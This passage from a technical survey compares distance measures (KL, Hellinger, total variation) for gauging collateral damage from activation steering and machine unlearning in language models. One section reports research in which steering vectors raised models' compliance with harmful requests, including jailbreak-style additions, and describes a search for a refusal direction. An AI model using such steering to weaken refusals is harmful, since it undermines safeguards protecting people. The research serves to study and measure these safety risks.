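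Sometimes a researcher has only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, for example because storing the full vocabulary takes too much memory. If these tokens contribute s to the Bhattacharyya coefficient, and the missing tokens have total probability r before steering and r′ after, the true coefficient lies between s and s + √(r r′). When s is 0.895 and r and r′ are both 0.1, the Hellinger distance could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.32. Even the 512 most likely tokens left out about 10% of the probability in Picozzi's texts, so this uncertainty can be larger than the effect of a gentle intervention.

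### Estimating the total from samples

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between whole responses exactly, because there are too many possible responses. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample responses from the unsteered model and average ln(P(y)/Q(y)). Individual terms can be negative. In the film example, the term is −1.39 whenever the model samples "awful". With few samples, the estimate can also be negative, although the true divergence never is.

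Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, recommend computing the exact next-token KL at every position of each sampled response and adding up the values. They prove that this estimate is correct on average, is never negative and varies no more than the simple method's estimate. They tested it by comparing a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning for positive film reviews. Both methods gave an average divergence of 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for theirs, so the simple method would need about twice as many samples to be equally precise. A third method, common in training software, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

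The overlap between whole responses, BC, can be estimated by averaging √(Q(y)/P(y)) over responses sampled from the unsteered model. The variance of each term is at most 1 − BC², so 100 responses give a standard error of no more than 0.1. This limit is a practical advantage over KL, whose simple estimate has none. But the limit helps little with long responses, because their true overlap is often much smaller than 0.1 and the estimate then shows only that d_H is close to 1.

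An outside tester may see only the text of responses, not their probabilities. The tester can then sort the responses into a few categories, such as answers and refusals, and compute the Hellinger distance between the category frequencies with and without steering. Apart from sampling error, this distance is a lower bound on the distance between the full response distributions, because merging outcomes never increases the distance. Counting identical responses would not work, because almost every long response is unique.

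### Effects that reach later tokens

The pullback metric G leaves out the effects that reach later tokens through attention. If G_t is the corresponding metric for the effect on the distribution t tokens later, the chain rule gives, for a small change at one position,

KL(P||Q) ≈ ½ dhᵀ (G_0 + E[G_1] + E[G_2] + …) dh

A metric based on the next token alone includes only G_0. The omitted terms cannot be negative, so for small steps the metric can only underestimate the total.

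When steering acts at every position, the effects of different positions can reinforce or cancel one another. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, model this with a simple equation. Steering one token raises the activation's alignment with the target by g at the next token, and a fraction φ of any rise carries over from each token to the next. If every token is steered, the rise levels off at g/(1 − φ). For example, if φ were 0.8, this would be five times g.

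The researchers use this approximate equation to design a controller that steers more often when recent tokens have fallen short of the target. In tests on two models, they compared ways of choosing which tokens to steer, keeping the fraction of steered tokens the same. Their controller and a simpler rule that steers the least aligned tokens changed behaviour the most and harmed fluency the least. A vector's effect can therefore depend on which tokens it changes, even when its strength and the number of steered tokens stay the same.

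Picozzi tested whether an update designed with next-token metrics also causes less change over whole continuations. His other steering experiments mostly computed a new direction for each prompt, but here he learned one shared update for each combination of model and goal. The goals were to favour true statements and to reduce flattery. He learned each update from four donor prompts, with the metric averaged over four reference prompts, then added it unchanged at the last token of eight new prompts.

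The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 settings (four models, two goals and three strengths), but the effects were small. The weakest changed the log-odds by 0.013, which would raise a probability of 50% to 50.3%.

Picozzi measured side effects by summing the KL divergence over fixed continuations of the reference prompts. The shared update caused about a sixth to a third as much divergence as a Euclidean update with the same effect on the donor prompts. It also caused less than half as much as an update whose metric came from the donor prompts, so the choice of reference prompts mattered.

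However, the continuations came from the same four prompts he had used to build the metric, so the result doesn't show that the update would spare other unrelated prompts. The total also includes the first token of each continuation, which the metric was designed to protect. Separate results for each position would show how much of the reduction extends to later tokens. He also matched the two updates by their effect on the donor prompts, so their effects on the new prompts may have differed.

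### What to report with a distance

To let others reproduce a published distance, researchers should state:

- the formula, including the direction of KL and any constant factor in the Hellinger distance
- the model, the layer, the steering vector, its strength and the token positions it changes
- the prompts, and whether each prompt or each token counts equally
- the source of the prefixes and the number of tokens scored
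- the sampling temperature and any tokens left out
- the summary used (average, total or quantile), with response lengths before and after steering
- the estimation method, the number of samples and the uncertainty
- the distance measured with a steering strength of zero

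## Do changes in the output distribution track losses of capability and safety?

To find out whether steering made a model worse at anything, researchers give the steered and unsteered models the same tests and compare their scores. A distance alone doesn't show this, even when fully documented. If small distances reliably went with small losses, measuring a distance could replace many of these tests. There is little evidence for such a link, partly because distances and test scores depend on different things.

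### What the tests measure

Besides MMLU, common tests include TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. Rules can't measure qualities such as coherence, so researchers usually have another language model rate the responses.

All these scores show whether a change is a gain or a loss, but only in the abilities the questions test. A distance over the full vocabulary includes every change in probability on the chosen prompts, but it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

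Suppose a model begins an answer with "Sure" 95% of the time and "Certainly" 5% of the time, and steering reverses these probabilities. The Hellinger distance is 0.75 and the forward KL divergence is 2.65. Both are very large, but the answer that follows can be just as good.

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and steering changes the first word from "No" to "Yes" with the same probabilities as before. The distances are also the same, but this change could injure someone. If the Hellinger distance is 0.02 on each of 499 other prompts, this one raises the average only from 0.020 to 0.021. Average KL is more sensitive, rising from 0.0016 to 0.0069. Accuracy on a 500-question test that included this question would fall by 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

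Multiple-choice scoring further weakens the link between the distance and the benchmark score, because usually only the model's top-ranked option counts. If the right option falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the only other option rises to 0.51, the model gets the question wrong, although the Hellinger distance is only 0.014. The score doesn't change if the right option falls from 0.90 to 0.55 and three wrong options split the rest equally before and after, even though the distance is 0.29.

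### Coherent answers and lost knowledge

A high coherence rating doesn't rule out a large loss of knowledge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three methods of steering Llama-3.3-70B to counteract an instruction to be dishonest or dismissive. The fixed method adds the same vector at every token. The other two act only on tokens whose activations lie on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary. The target method moves these activations to a set position on the other side, and the mirror method reflects them across the boundary.

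| | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (0–100) | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Coherence (0–100) | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| Change in MMLU, points | −13 | −16 | −3 |
| Compassion (0–100) | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Coherence (0–100) | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| Change in MMLU, points | −7 | −4 | 0 |

In the honesty test, coherence ratings differed by at most two points, but MMLU losses ranged from 3 to 16 points. The mirror method's smaller loss may partly reflect weaker steering, since the method also restored less honesty.

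The researchers attribute the 16-point loss to the boundary's position. In Llama, neutral text such as exam questions tends to lie near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the target method altered activations that needed no correction. Both selective methods preserved capability in a Qwen model.

The study's other check, the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text, also failed to detect this loss. For the target method, that score was best near the steering strength that lowered the MMLU result by 16 points. It was measured on the honesty scenarios, where steering was supposed to have an effect. A KL divergence measured on the MMLU questions would probably have revealed the loss.

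### Stable exam scores and changed refusals

Exam scores can also miss a change in safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with CAA vectors for nine traits, including openness and sycophancy. None of the vectors targeted refusal. The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, both as written and with simple additions meant to get around its safeguards. Depending on the vector, compliance rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. For requests as written, the change was usually below 15 points.

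They ran MMLU and TriviaQA for three of the traits, steering each in both directions:

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | Largest change | TriviaQA, unsteered | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 0.0 | 33.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 8.5 | 47.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 3.2 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 1.5 | 64.2 | 0.0 |

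Llama lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points on MMLU in all six steered conditions, so Li and colleagues are too generous when they describe these scores as virtually unchanged. The largest change in Qwen 7B's score was a gain. Gemma scored below the 25% that guessing would give, so its score had almost no room to fall. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score in every condition, to one decimal place. This is surprising because their MMLU scores changed, and steering may not have been active during the TriviaQA test.

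The larger Qwen models provide the best evidence that steering can change safety more than it changes exam scores. In Qwen 14B, MMLU changed by at most 3.2 points, but compliance under one kind of attack changed by an average of 20.6 points across traits and steering strengths.

The researchers didn't measure distances for these vectors. The change would probably have shown up in a distance measured on the harmful requests, because moving from refusal to compliance alters the opening words, where KL divergence often peaks. It might not have shown up on harmless requests. Li and colleagues also looked for a refusal direction, a direction in the activations that controls whether the model declines. They considered only directions whose removal caused an average KL divergence below 0.1 on harmless prompts, and chose the one among them that most affected refusals of harmful prompts. Such a search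 works only because an intervention can have a small effect on one set of prompts and a large effect on another.

### Passing three tests and failing a fourth

Raj limited how much accuracy a model could lose on three tests (MMLU, a science exam and a commonsense reasoning test). A steering strength passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the permitted loss on all three. Raj chose a strength this way for each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, then tested the chosen strengths on new questions.

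The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the original and new questions. The effects on capability carried over less reliably. When the permitted loss was 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations allowed no steering, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both the behaviour and capability checks on new questions. When it was 3 points, 40 of 55 passed.

Sampling noise accounts for some of the failures at the 1-point threshold, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering corrects 3% of the answers to 1,500 questions and makes another 3% wrong. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is about 0.63 points, so the lower end of the interval will usually fall below −1 point and the intervention will fail despite doing no net harm.

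Passing also did not prevent losses in other abilities. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, or six or seven questions. Because the test had only 64 questions, only 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a decline. The average is more reliable than any single result, but less reliable than an average of 56 independent tests, because every setting was tested on the same questions.

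The tests of behaviour were similarly limited, because Raj measured it mainly through a choice between two answers. When the models wrote free responses, steering changed sycophancy in the intended order, but steering for either more or less hallucination slightly increased it. Some of Llama 3.1's steered responses never ended, which a two-way choice cannot show.

### Setting the strength by KL divergence

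In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) steered reasoning models towards shorter chains of thought, using a vector computed from 50 pairs of long and short solutions. They chose the steering strength by requiring the KL divergence KL(p||q) to be at most ε = 0.001.

Their formula uses the length a of the change in the logits for a coefficient of 1. The variance of the logit changes can't exceed half their squared length, so for small steps KL is at most (αa)²/4. The largest permitted coefficient is therefore about

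α = 2√ε / a

and a correction for curvature makes it smaller. With ε = 0.001, the changes to all the logits have a combined length of at most 0.063, which can alter the odds between any two tokens by no more than about 9%.

This limit is usually far stricter than needed to limit the divergence. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the output, but it adds to a. If steering changed 100,000 logits by independent random amounts of similar size, the upper bound on KL would be at least 50,000 times the typical KL. The output Fisher matrix avoids this problem by weighting each change by the token's probability.

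In another respect, the limit is too loose. Azizi and colleagues estimate a by its median over 50 activations, so the formula underestimates how sensitive the logits are for up to half of those activations. The calculation also covers only the next token.

Azizi and colleagues report that steering shortened the working by up to 67% without lowering accuracy. In QwQ-32B, it cut the length by about half on two sets of maths problems. *Steer2Edit* (2026) tried the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, found essentially no change in length or accuracy, and calls the calculated strength overly conservative. The formula could explain that result, but something else would then have to explain the large reductions in the original experiments, such as small effects that build up over hundreds of tokens. Azizi and colleagues used a single KL limit, so their results don't establish how accuracy changes as the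 divergence grows.

Other steering vectors with the same aim have done much more damage. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested prompting and several steering methods on three models. These are the results for shortening maths solutions in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.6% |
| Prompting | −29.6% | 47.2% |
| Linear probe | −22.8% | 33.8% |
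| PCA of paired differences | −20.0% | 30.6% |
| CAA | −19.3% | 30.6% |
| PCA | −3.0% | 49.0% |
| Inference-time intervention | +2.1% | 51.8% |

Three steering methods shortened the solutions by about a fifth and reduced accuracy by 17 to 20 points. Prompting shortened them more but reduced accuracy by only 3.4 points, so shorter solutions can't by themselves explain the loss. In the other two models, steering barely changed the length, and accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the unsteered score. The benchmark doesn't measure the distance between output distributions, so it can't show whether a KL limit would have ruled out the three damaging vectors.

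*RealControlBench* also tests whether a good first decision leads to a finished task. The model has to call a software tool, ask for missing information or decline because no suitable tool exists. With PCA steering, Qwen3-8B made the correct first decision in 42.0% of cases, compared with 40.5% with prompting. But when a follow-up message supplied the missing information, the steered model completed the call in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 24.5% with prompting. Scoring only the first response would therefore rank PCA steering above prompting, even though it completed fewer tasks.

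Small benchmarks can exaggerate gains as well as losses. One steering method appeared to raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a difficult maths contest from 10.0% to 26.7%, which is an increase from three to eight correct answers out of 30.

### Predicting which behaviours will change

Choosing suitable tests requires some idea of what steering will affect. One common approach, comparing the steering vector with vectors for other behaviours, predicted side effects poorly when Ong and colleagues measured them among 67 behaviours in three models. The approach assumes that similar directions have similar effects, but the best of five similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

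Cosine similarity between steering vectors cannot fully predict side effects, because it is the same in both directions and side effects may not be. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% did so in opposite directions, so that steering towards A increased B but steering towards B reduced A. The inner product under the pullback metric, v_AᵀG v_B, is also symmetric, so replacing cosine similarity with Fisher geometry would not remove the problem.

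Ong and colleagues got better predictions by treating the two behaviours differently. They fitted a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steered layer, using only unsteered text. They also trained a probe r_B to recognise behaviour B at the later layer. Their forecast for the effect of steering vector v_A on B is

(W v_A) · r_B

W is used like the Jacobian in the pullback metric, but it is an average over many texts instead of a derivative at one activation. The forecast is linear in the steering vector v, so reversing v reverses the forecast, but the predicted KL divergence, ½ vᵀG v, is the same for v and −v.

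For the 10% of behaviour pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast was less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors identified the largest effects more accurately, though it requires steering experiments that the forecast doesn't need.

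These results depend on a judge model's scores. A second judge model's scores agreed closely with the first's, but blind human ratings reproduced the expected order for only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

Ong and colleagues also found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal. This appears to contradict Li and colleagues, who found correlations of about −0.8 to −0.99 between that similarity and compliance with harmful requests in most of their tests. But Ong and colleagues rated refusal on borderline requests, many of them legitimate, whereas Li and colleagues counted successful attacks and had only nine vectors per model. Even in Li and colleagues' experiments, removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced the change in compliance by only about 11% to 25%, depending on the model.

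### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here tests whether KL, Hellinger or Fisher-Rao distance best predicts capability loss. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* has much of the necessary data, since it evaluates 23 methods, many at several strengths, on knowledge, maths, language quality and safety. But its 15 metrics don't include a distance between output distributions.

Raj comes closest to testing this. Across 56 settings, the length of the steering vector relative to the activation had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the drop in performance on GSM8K and 0.82 with the rise in prediction loss on Wikipedia text. If the unsteered model had written the text, the average rise in prediction loss per token would equal the forward KL. On text written by people, the rise measures the change in the output distribution only indirectly, because steering can also happen to improve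 the predictions.

Raj scored KL-matched random vectors only on the target behaviour. Running the exams on them too would show whether interventions with equal KL cause similar capability losses.

For a full comparison, researchers would steer several models with many vectors, in both directions and at several strengths. For each setting, they would compute forward and reverse KL, Hellinger distance and total variation on one set of ordinary prompts, then use other prompts to measure exam scores, instruction-following and responses to harmful requests. The Fisher-Rao distance would add little, because for any single prompt it ranks changes in the output distribution in the same order as the Hellinger distance.

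The analysis would have to compare different vectors. If a researcher only increased the strength of one vector, nearly every distance and most losses of capability and safety would rise together, so all the distances would look like good predictors. A more informative test would compare vectors that have the same target effect and check whether a distance predicts their losses better than vector length does. Testing the prediction on models left out of the analysis would guard against a rule that works for only one model.

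A distance also doesn't show whether steering raised or lowered a test score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. For small coefficients, then, a test score seems to change roughly in proportion to α, whereas KL grows with α² and is the same for both signs. A distance may predict the number of changed answers better than the net loss, so researchers should count answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right.

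### What a small distance guarantees

Although nobody has established how well distances predict test scores, they do limit how much some scores can change. Let f_i be the score for output i, between 0 and 1. The change in the average score is

Σ_i (p_i − q_i) f_i

The outputs that became less likely lost a total probability equal to the total variation distance (TV). No score exceeds 1, so the average score can fall by at most TV, and by the same reasoning it can rise by at most TV. It falls by exactly TV when the score is 1 for every output that became less likely and 0 for the rest.

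This guarantee covers every score computed from those outputs, including scores on future tests. It also holds on average over a set of prompts, so if the average TV is 0.02, no such score can change by more than 2 points out of 100.

Hellinger distance and KL give looser limits of √2 d_H and √(KL/2), the second by Pinsker's inequality. The two limits agree for small proportional changes, but the Hellinger limit is tighter when steering nearly eliminates a rare token. In the earlier example, where a token's probability fell from 0.01 to 0.00001, KL gives a limit of 17 percentage points, Hellinger gives 10, and the TV is 1. Anyone who has p and q can compute TV directly, so it is the best choice for this purpose.

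The guarantee assumes that the model samples its answer from the distribution. If a test counts only the top-ranked option, a TV of 0.02 is enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one, as in the example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. But the top option can't change if its lead over the next is more than twice the TV, which a researcher can check for each question.

Like the Hellinger limit for whole responses, the guarantee quickly becomes useless as answers get longer. Azizi and colleagues give one example solution that is 603 tokens long. Even if the KL is at most 0.001 at every token, the average score for solutions of that length could change by up to 55 points. At 2,000 tokens the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. A benchmark is much more informative for long answers because it scores the finished answer.

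A small distance on one set of prompts does not guarantee that steering has little effect on other prompts. The target and mirror methods, for example, leave an activation unchanged whenever it lies on the acceptable side of the boundary. On prompts where this is true of every token, all the distances are zero, however much the method changes other answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* gives a practical example, comparing English prompts with prompts in four other languages. In the smaller of its two models, 11 of the 13 methods shown reduced how well responses addressed the request more in the other languages than in English. For HyperSteer, this loss rose from 0.34 in English to 0.72 in the other languages on a two-point scale, while the effect on the target concept stayed almost the same.

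If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a model's normal use have an average TV of 0.02, the average over all such use is below 0.06 with 95% confidence, because TV always lies between 0 and 1. KL has no upper limit, so a sample average alone gives no comparable bound. The TV bound covers only the average. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the sample would probably contain none of these requests, and steering could change every answer to them while adding at most 0.0001 to the average TV.

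A benchmark score supports a similar but narrower claim. With enough questions, it can show that accuracy on that kind of question fell by no more than a stated amount, whatever the length of the answers. That result doesn't extend to a different skill, as the GSM8K losses showed. An average over exam questions is also no better than an average distance at detecting changes in how the model responds to rare, dangerous requests. Detecting those changes requires a separate test with enough harmful requests to measure how often the model complies.

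## How does unlearning research measure collateral damage, and would these distances help?

Unlearning removes particular knowledge, or the influence of particular training data, from a trained model while keeping everything else. People want to use it on private records, copyrighted text and information that could help someone build a weapon. Unlike steering, it usually changes the weights, but as with steering, researchers have to separate the intended change from collateral damage. In small experiments, unlearning researchers have an advantage over steering researchers because they can train the model that the intervention is supposed to produce.

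### Two reference models

In unlearning research, the forget set is the training data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. A model trained only on the retain set, called the retrained model, shows how a model behaves without training on the forget set. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive, so unlearning methods try to approximate the retrained model.

The unlearned model's outputs should be close to the original model's on retained data and to the retrained model's on forgotten data. There is no single right distance from the original model on forgotten data, because a model trained only on the retained data can often still predict part of it.

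In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) fine-tuned image-and-text models on multiple-choice questions, then tried to make them forget 100 of those questions. Before unlearning, the models answered 95% to 100% of the 100 correctly. Models trained without them still answered 77% to 85% correctly, so an unlearned model that gets nearly all of them wrong has lost more than it learned from those questions.

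Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive exactly how much forgetting an example should change the model's prediction for it in linear regression. When one example is forgotten, retraining changes that prediction by ke, where e is the original model's error on the example and k is the example's leverage, which is high when the retained data contain little that resembles it. If e = 0.2, the prediction should move by 0.1 when k = 0.5, but by only 0.002 when k = 0.01.

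A common unlearning method, gradient difference, minimises the loss on retained data minus ρ times the loss on forgotten data. Its prediction overshoots the retrained model's by

ρk(1 + k)e / (1 − ρk)

With ρ = 1, the prediction moves by 0.4 in total when k = 0.5, which is four times the right amount, and by 0.004 when k = 0.01, which is twice the right amount. The overshoot grows without limit as ρk approaches 1. A similar formula gives the damage to retained predictions, which depends on how strongly changes aimed at the forgotten example also affect those predictions.

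### The scores in use

Unlearning researchers have long compared unlearned models with retrained ones. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes an early definition under which forgetting is complete only if the KL divergence between the two models' outputs is zero. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, lists KL divergence and the Euclidean distance between the two models' weights among the common measures.

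Training is random, so retraining many times produces a distribution of models. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, defines success by how close the distribution of unlearned models is to this one. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) introduces a practical version called KLoM, a KL divergence between the outputs of many unlearned models and those of many reference models on the same input. KLoM differs from the KL divergence between two models' next-token distributions.

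Researchers also use KL as a training penalty, adding λ KL(p||q), averaged over retained data, to the unlearning loss. Here p comes from the original model and λ sets the penalty's strength. For small changes, this penalty is proportional to the squared Fisher length. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (2024) similarly measures the size of an update step by its effect on the outputs instead of its length in weight space.

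Many papers report only accuracy or loss on the two sets, which can hide large differences in output. Accuracy doesn't show which wrong answers a model gives or how confident it is in them. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) removed five people from a face-recognition model. Two methods matched the retrained model's accuracy of 0% on those people's faces, but their output probabilities were on average 0.42 and 0.81 away from the retrained model's, on a scale with a maximum of 1.41.

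These figures come from a vision transformer. The paper's ResNet-18 results are harder to use. They include a distance of 1.04 on retained images between two models that are both at least 97% accurate on those images, and two models that accurate cannot be that far apart.

Andreou and colleagues call their measure activation distance, although it is the Euclidean distance between output probabilities. Khan and colleagues use the same name for a distance between hidden activations. Andreou and colleagues' measure would become √2 times a root-mean-square Hellinger distance if it used the square roots of the probabilities instead.

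Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with loss when they removed one class from a model that recognises handwritten digits. The methods they compared matched the retrained model's loss on the forget set, but differed widely in KL divergence from the retrained model and in accuracy on the forgotten digit.

They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that when a model learns a new task, its forward KL divergence from the original model on that task predicts how much performance it loses on earlier tasks. This is evidence that an output divergence can predict damage, though it comes from fine-tuning, not steering.

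### Benchmarks for language models

Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and WMDP, shaped how researchers evaluate unlearning in language models. TOFU fine-tunes a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and researchers then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. Because the authors are fictional, anyone can train a reference model without the data to be removed. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and uses related MMLU subjects as the retain set. Models learn this knowledge during their original training, so WMDP has no retrained model to compare with. MUSE, another early benchmark, scores several kinds of behaviour.

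*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such benchmarks are weak measures of progress. Of 72 language-model unlearning papers from 2024, 82% used separate questions for forgotten and retained material. Small, harmless changes to the questions produced very different results.

One test replaced a wrong option in each retained MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be removed, and left the right answer in place. The accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU, the method the WMDP paper proposes, fell by 28%, to near the level of guessing. The original model's accuracy generally rose after the same change.

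A Hellinger distance on the unmodified questions might well have missed this damage, as accuracy did. But measuring the distance doesn't require an answer key, so a researcher could do it on a much wider range of text that mixes retained and removed topics.

The choice of reference also matters when a prompt mixes forgotten and retained material. Thaker and colleagues asked about a forgotten and a retained TOFU author in the same prompt. The retrained model named the retained author correctly and made up an answer about the other. One unlearned model refused to answer either question, and another answered both correctly. The retrained model is a suitable reference for the whole prompt, but the original model is the wrong one for the half about the forgotten author.

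Thaker and colleagues also nearly solved TOFU with a text search that blocks any exchange containing a forgotten author's name. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forgotten questions and left every retained answer unchanged, so every distance from the original model would be zero on the retained questions. On the forgotten ones, a distance from the retrained model would detect the filter, because a fixed refusal is far from the answer the retrained model would invent. It is unclear whether that should count against the filter, since many users would prefer the refusal.

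Khan and colleagues describe more recent work that examines the evaluation methods themselves. OpenUnlearning (2025) tests whether unlearning metrics are faithful and robust, and DUSK requires an unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. GEMMU (2026) found that the best-performing method can change with the learning rate.

### Whether an unlearning score is valid

Khan and colleagues check three things before they interpret any score: that the model learned the forget set, that the scorer recognises correct answers, and that the training code works as intended. Any of these can fail unnoticed. One dataset had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put copies of about half the forgotten questions into the retain set. One lenient scorer gave a model 0.87 for the right option letters and 0.84 for wrong ones. Two mistakes in the training set-up prevented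 the model from memorising the forget set, but the program finished normally.

Distances have these problems too. If a model never learned the forget set, the original and retrained models are already close, so an unlearning method that does nothing gets a good score.

After these checks, Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned models with retrained ones. For the 170 unlearned models that still had at least 70% accuracy on retained questions, they tested whether the unlearned model was closer to the retrained model than the original model was.

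| Measure of closeness to the retrained model | Closer than the original | Not closer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten and retained questions | 132 | 38 |
| Output probabilities on forgotten questions (Jensen-Shannon) | 65 | 105 |
| Hidden activations on forgotten questions | 11 | 159 |

Most methods brought the model's accuracy closer to the retrained model's, but most of the resulting models had output probabilities no closer to the retrained model's than before. Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether they looked only at accuracy or at the output distribution.

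In outputs, 49 of 85 models were closer on one dataset and 16 of 85 on the other. The study also retrained only one model for each setting. Two models retrained with different random seeds would also differ from each other, and without measuring that difference it is hard to tell how much of the remaining distance matters.

### Telling unlearned models from retrained ones

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) compares unlearned and retrained models through a guessing game. An observer receives the original model, the training data and two other models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained, and has to say which is which.

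One of their strategies adds noise to the forgotten images and sums KL(q||p) over them, where p is the original model's output and q is the candidate model's. Unlearned models scored much lower than retrained ones because they had stayed closer to the original. Another strategy uses membership inference, which predicts whether an example was in the training data. Many unlearning methods lowered this score below that of a model never trained on the data, which also made the unlearned models identifiable.

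The researchers tested four unlearning methods on ResNet-18 image classifiers, with 128 trials for each forget-set size. The observer was right more than 60% of the time at every size, and always right when the forget set was an entire class. When they varied the amount of added noise in one method, the KL score identified the unlearned model every time.

These success rates give a lower bound on the Hellinger distance between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models. Guessing correctly with probability s requires a total variation distance of at least 2s − 1 between the two possible orderings of the models. By the inequalities given earlier, this total variation distance is at most twice the Hellinger distance. A 60% success rate therefore implies an average Hellinger distance of at least 0.10, and certain success implies a distance of 1. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a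 closely related formal definition of unlearning, which limits the Rényi divergence between the two distributions. At order ½, this divergence equals −2 ln BC.

The game is a very strict test. Brimhall and colleagues prove that when training is random, no deterministic unlearning method can pass it, because the observer can run the method on the original model and see which candidate matches. So a method's failure doesn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten data.

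*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) shows that harmless differences in training can make a model fail a test of this kind. Its test distinguished the standard retrained model from models trained on the same retained data with a different batch size or half as many steps. The paper proposes testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original.

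### What Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances would add

The symmetry of Fisher-Rao and Hellinger distances is more useful in unlearning than in steering. A steered model has an obvious reference, the unsteered model, but when a researcher compares an unlearned model with a retrained one, neither is an earlier version of the other, so KL divergence has no natural direction.

The upper limit also helps, because some unlearning methods push the probability of an answer towards zero. Suppose the retrained model gives a forgotten answer a probability of 0.05. One unlearned model lowers it to one in a million and another to one in a trillion, and both scale up the other answers so that the probabilities still sum to one. KL from the retrained model is 0.49 for the first and 1.18 for the second, but d_H is about 0.16 for both. Hardly any user could notice the difference between the two unlearned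 models.

Brimhall and colleagues' KL score has the same weakness when the original model is extremely confident.

Hellinger distance satisfies the triangle inequality and KL doesn't, so the unlearned and retrained models' Hellinger distances from the original model limit how far apart they can be from each other. Suppose that, on the forget set, the average Hellinger distance from the original is 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.1 for the unlearned one. The two models must then be between 0.4 and 0.6 apart. If both were 0.5 from the original, they could be identical or very different. Matching the retrained model's distance from the original is therefore necessary for successful unlearning but not sufficient.

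However, the Jensen-Shannon divergence already has most of these properties. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses it instead of KL for these reasons and for its numerical stability. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses a closely related bounded penalty to train language models. The main additional benefit of Hellinger distance is its direct link to the number of samples an observer needs to tell two models apart.

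Any distance still requires a reference model to compare against. When the knowledge to be removed comes from a large model's original training, as in WMDP, researchers can compare against the original model on retained prompts, but for the forgotten prompts they usually have no model retrained without that knowledge.

### Hellinger distance as a training loss

Unlearning research uses Hellinger quantities mainly for purposes other than scoring side effects. The proofs in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) use a family of overlap measures that includes BC. The most direct practical use is in image generation, in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2025).

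They fine-tuned diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many steps, so that they would stop drawing a chosen subject or style. Training makes the output for an unwanted prompt match the output for a substitute prompt. At each step, both outputs are Gaussian distributions with the same spread, so the KL divergence is proportional to the mean squared error (MSE), the usual loss. The squared Hellinger distance is

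d_H² = 1 − exp(−KL/4)

The Hellinger loss levels off when the outputs are far apart. The researchers' version multiplies each example's MSE gradient by exp(−MSE), so the examples with the largest differences have little influence on training.

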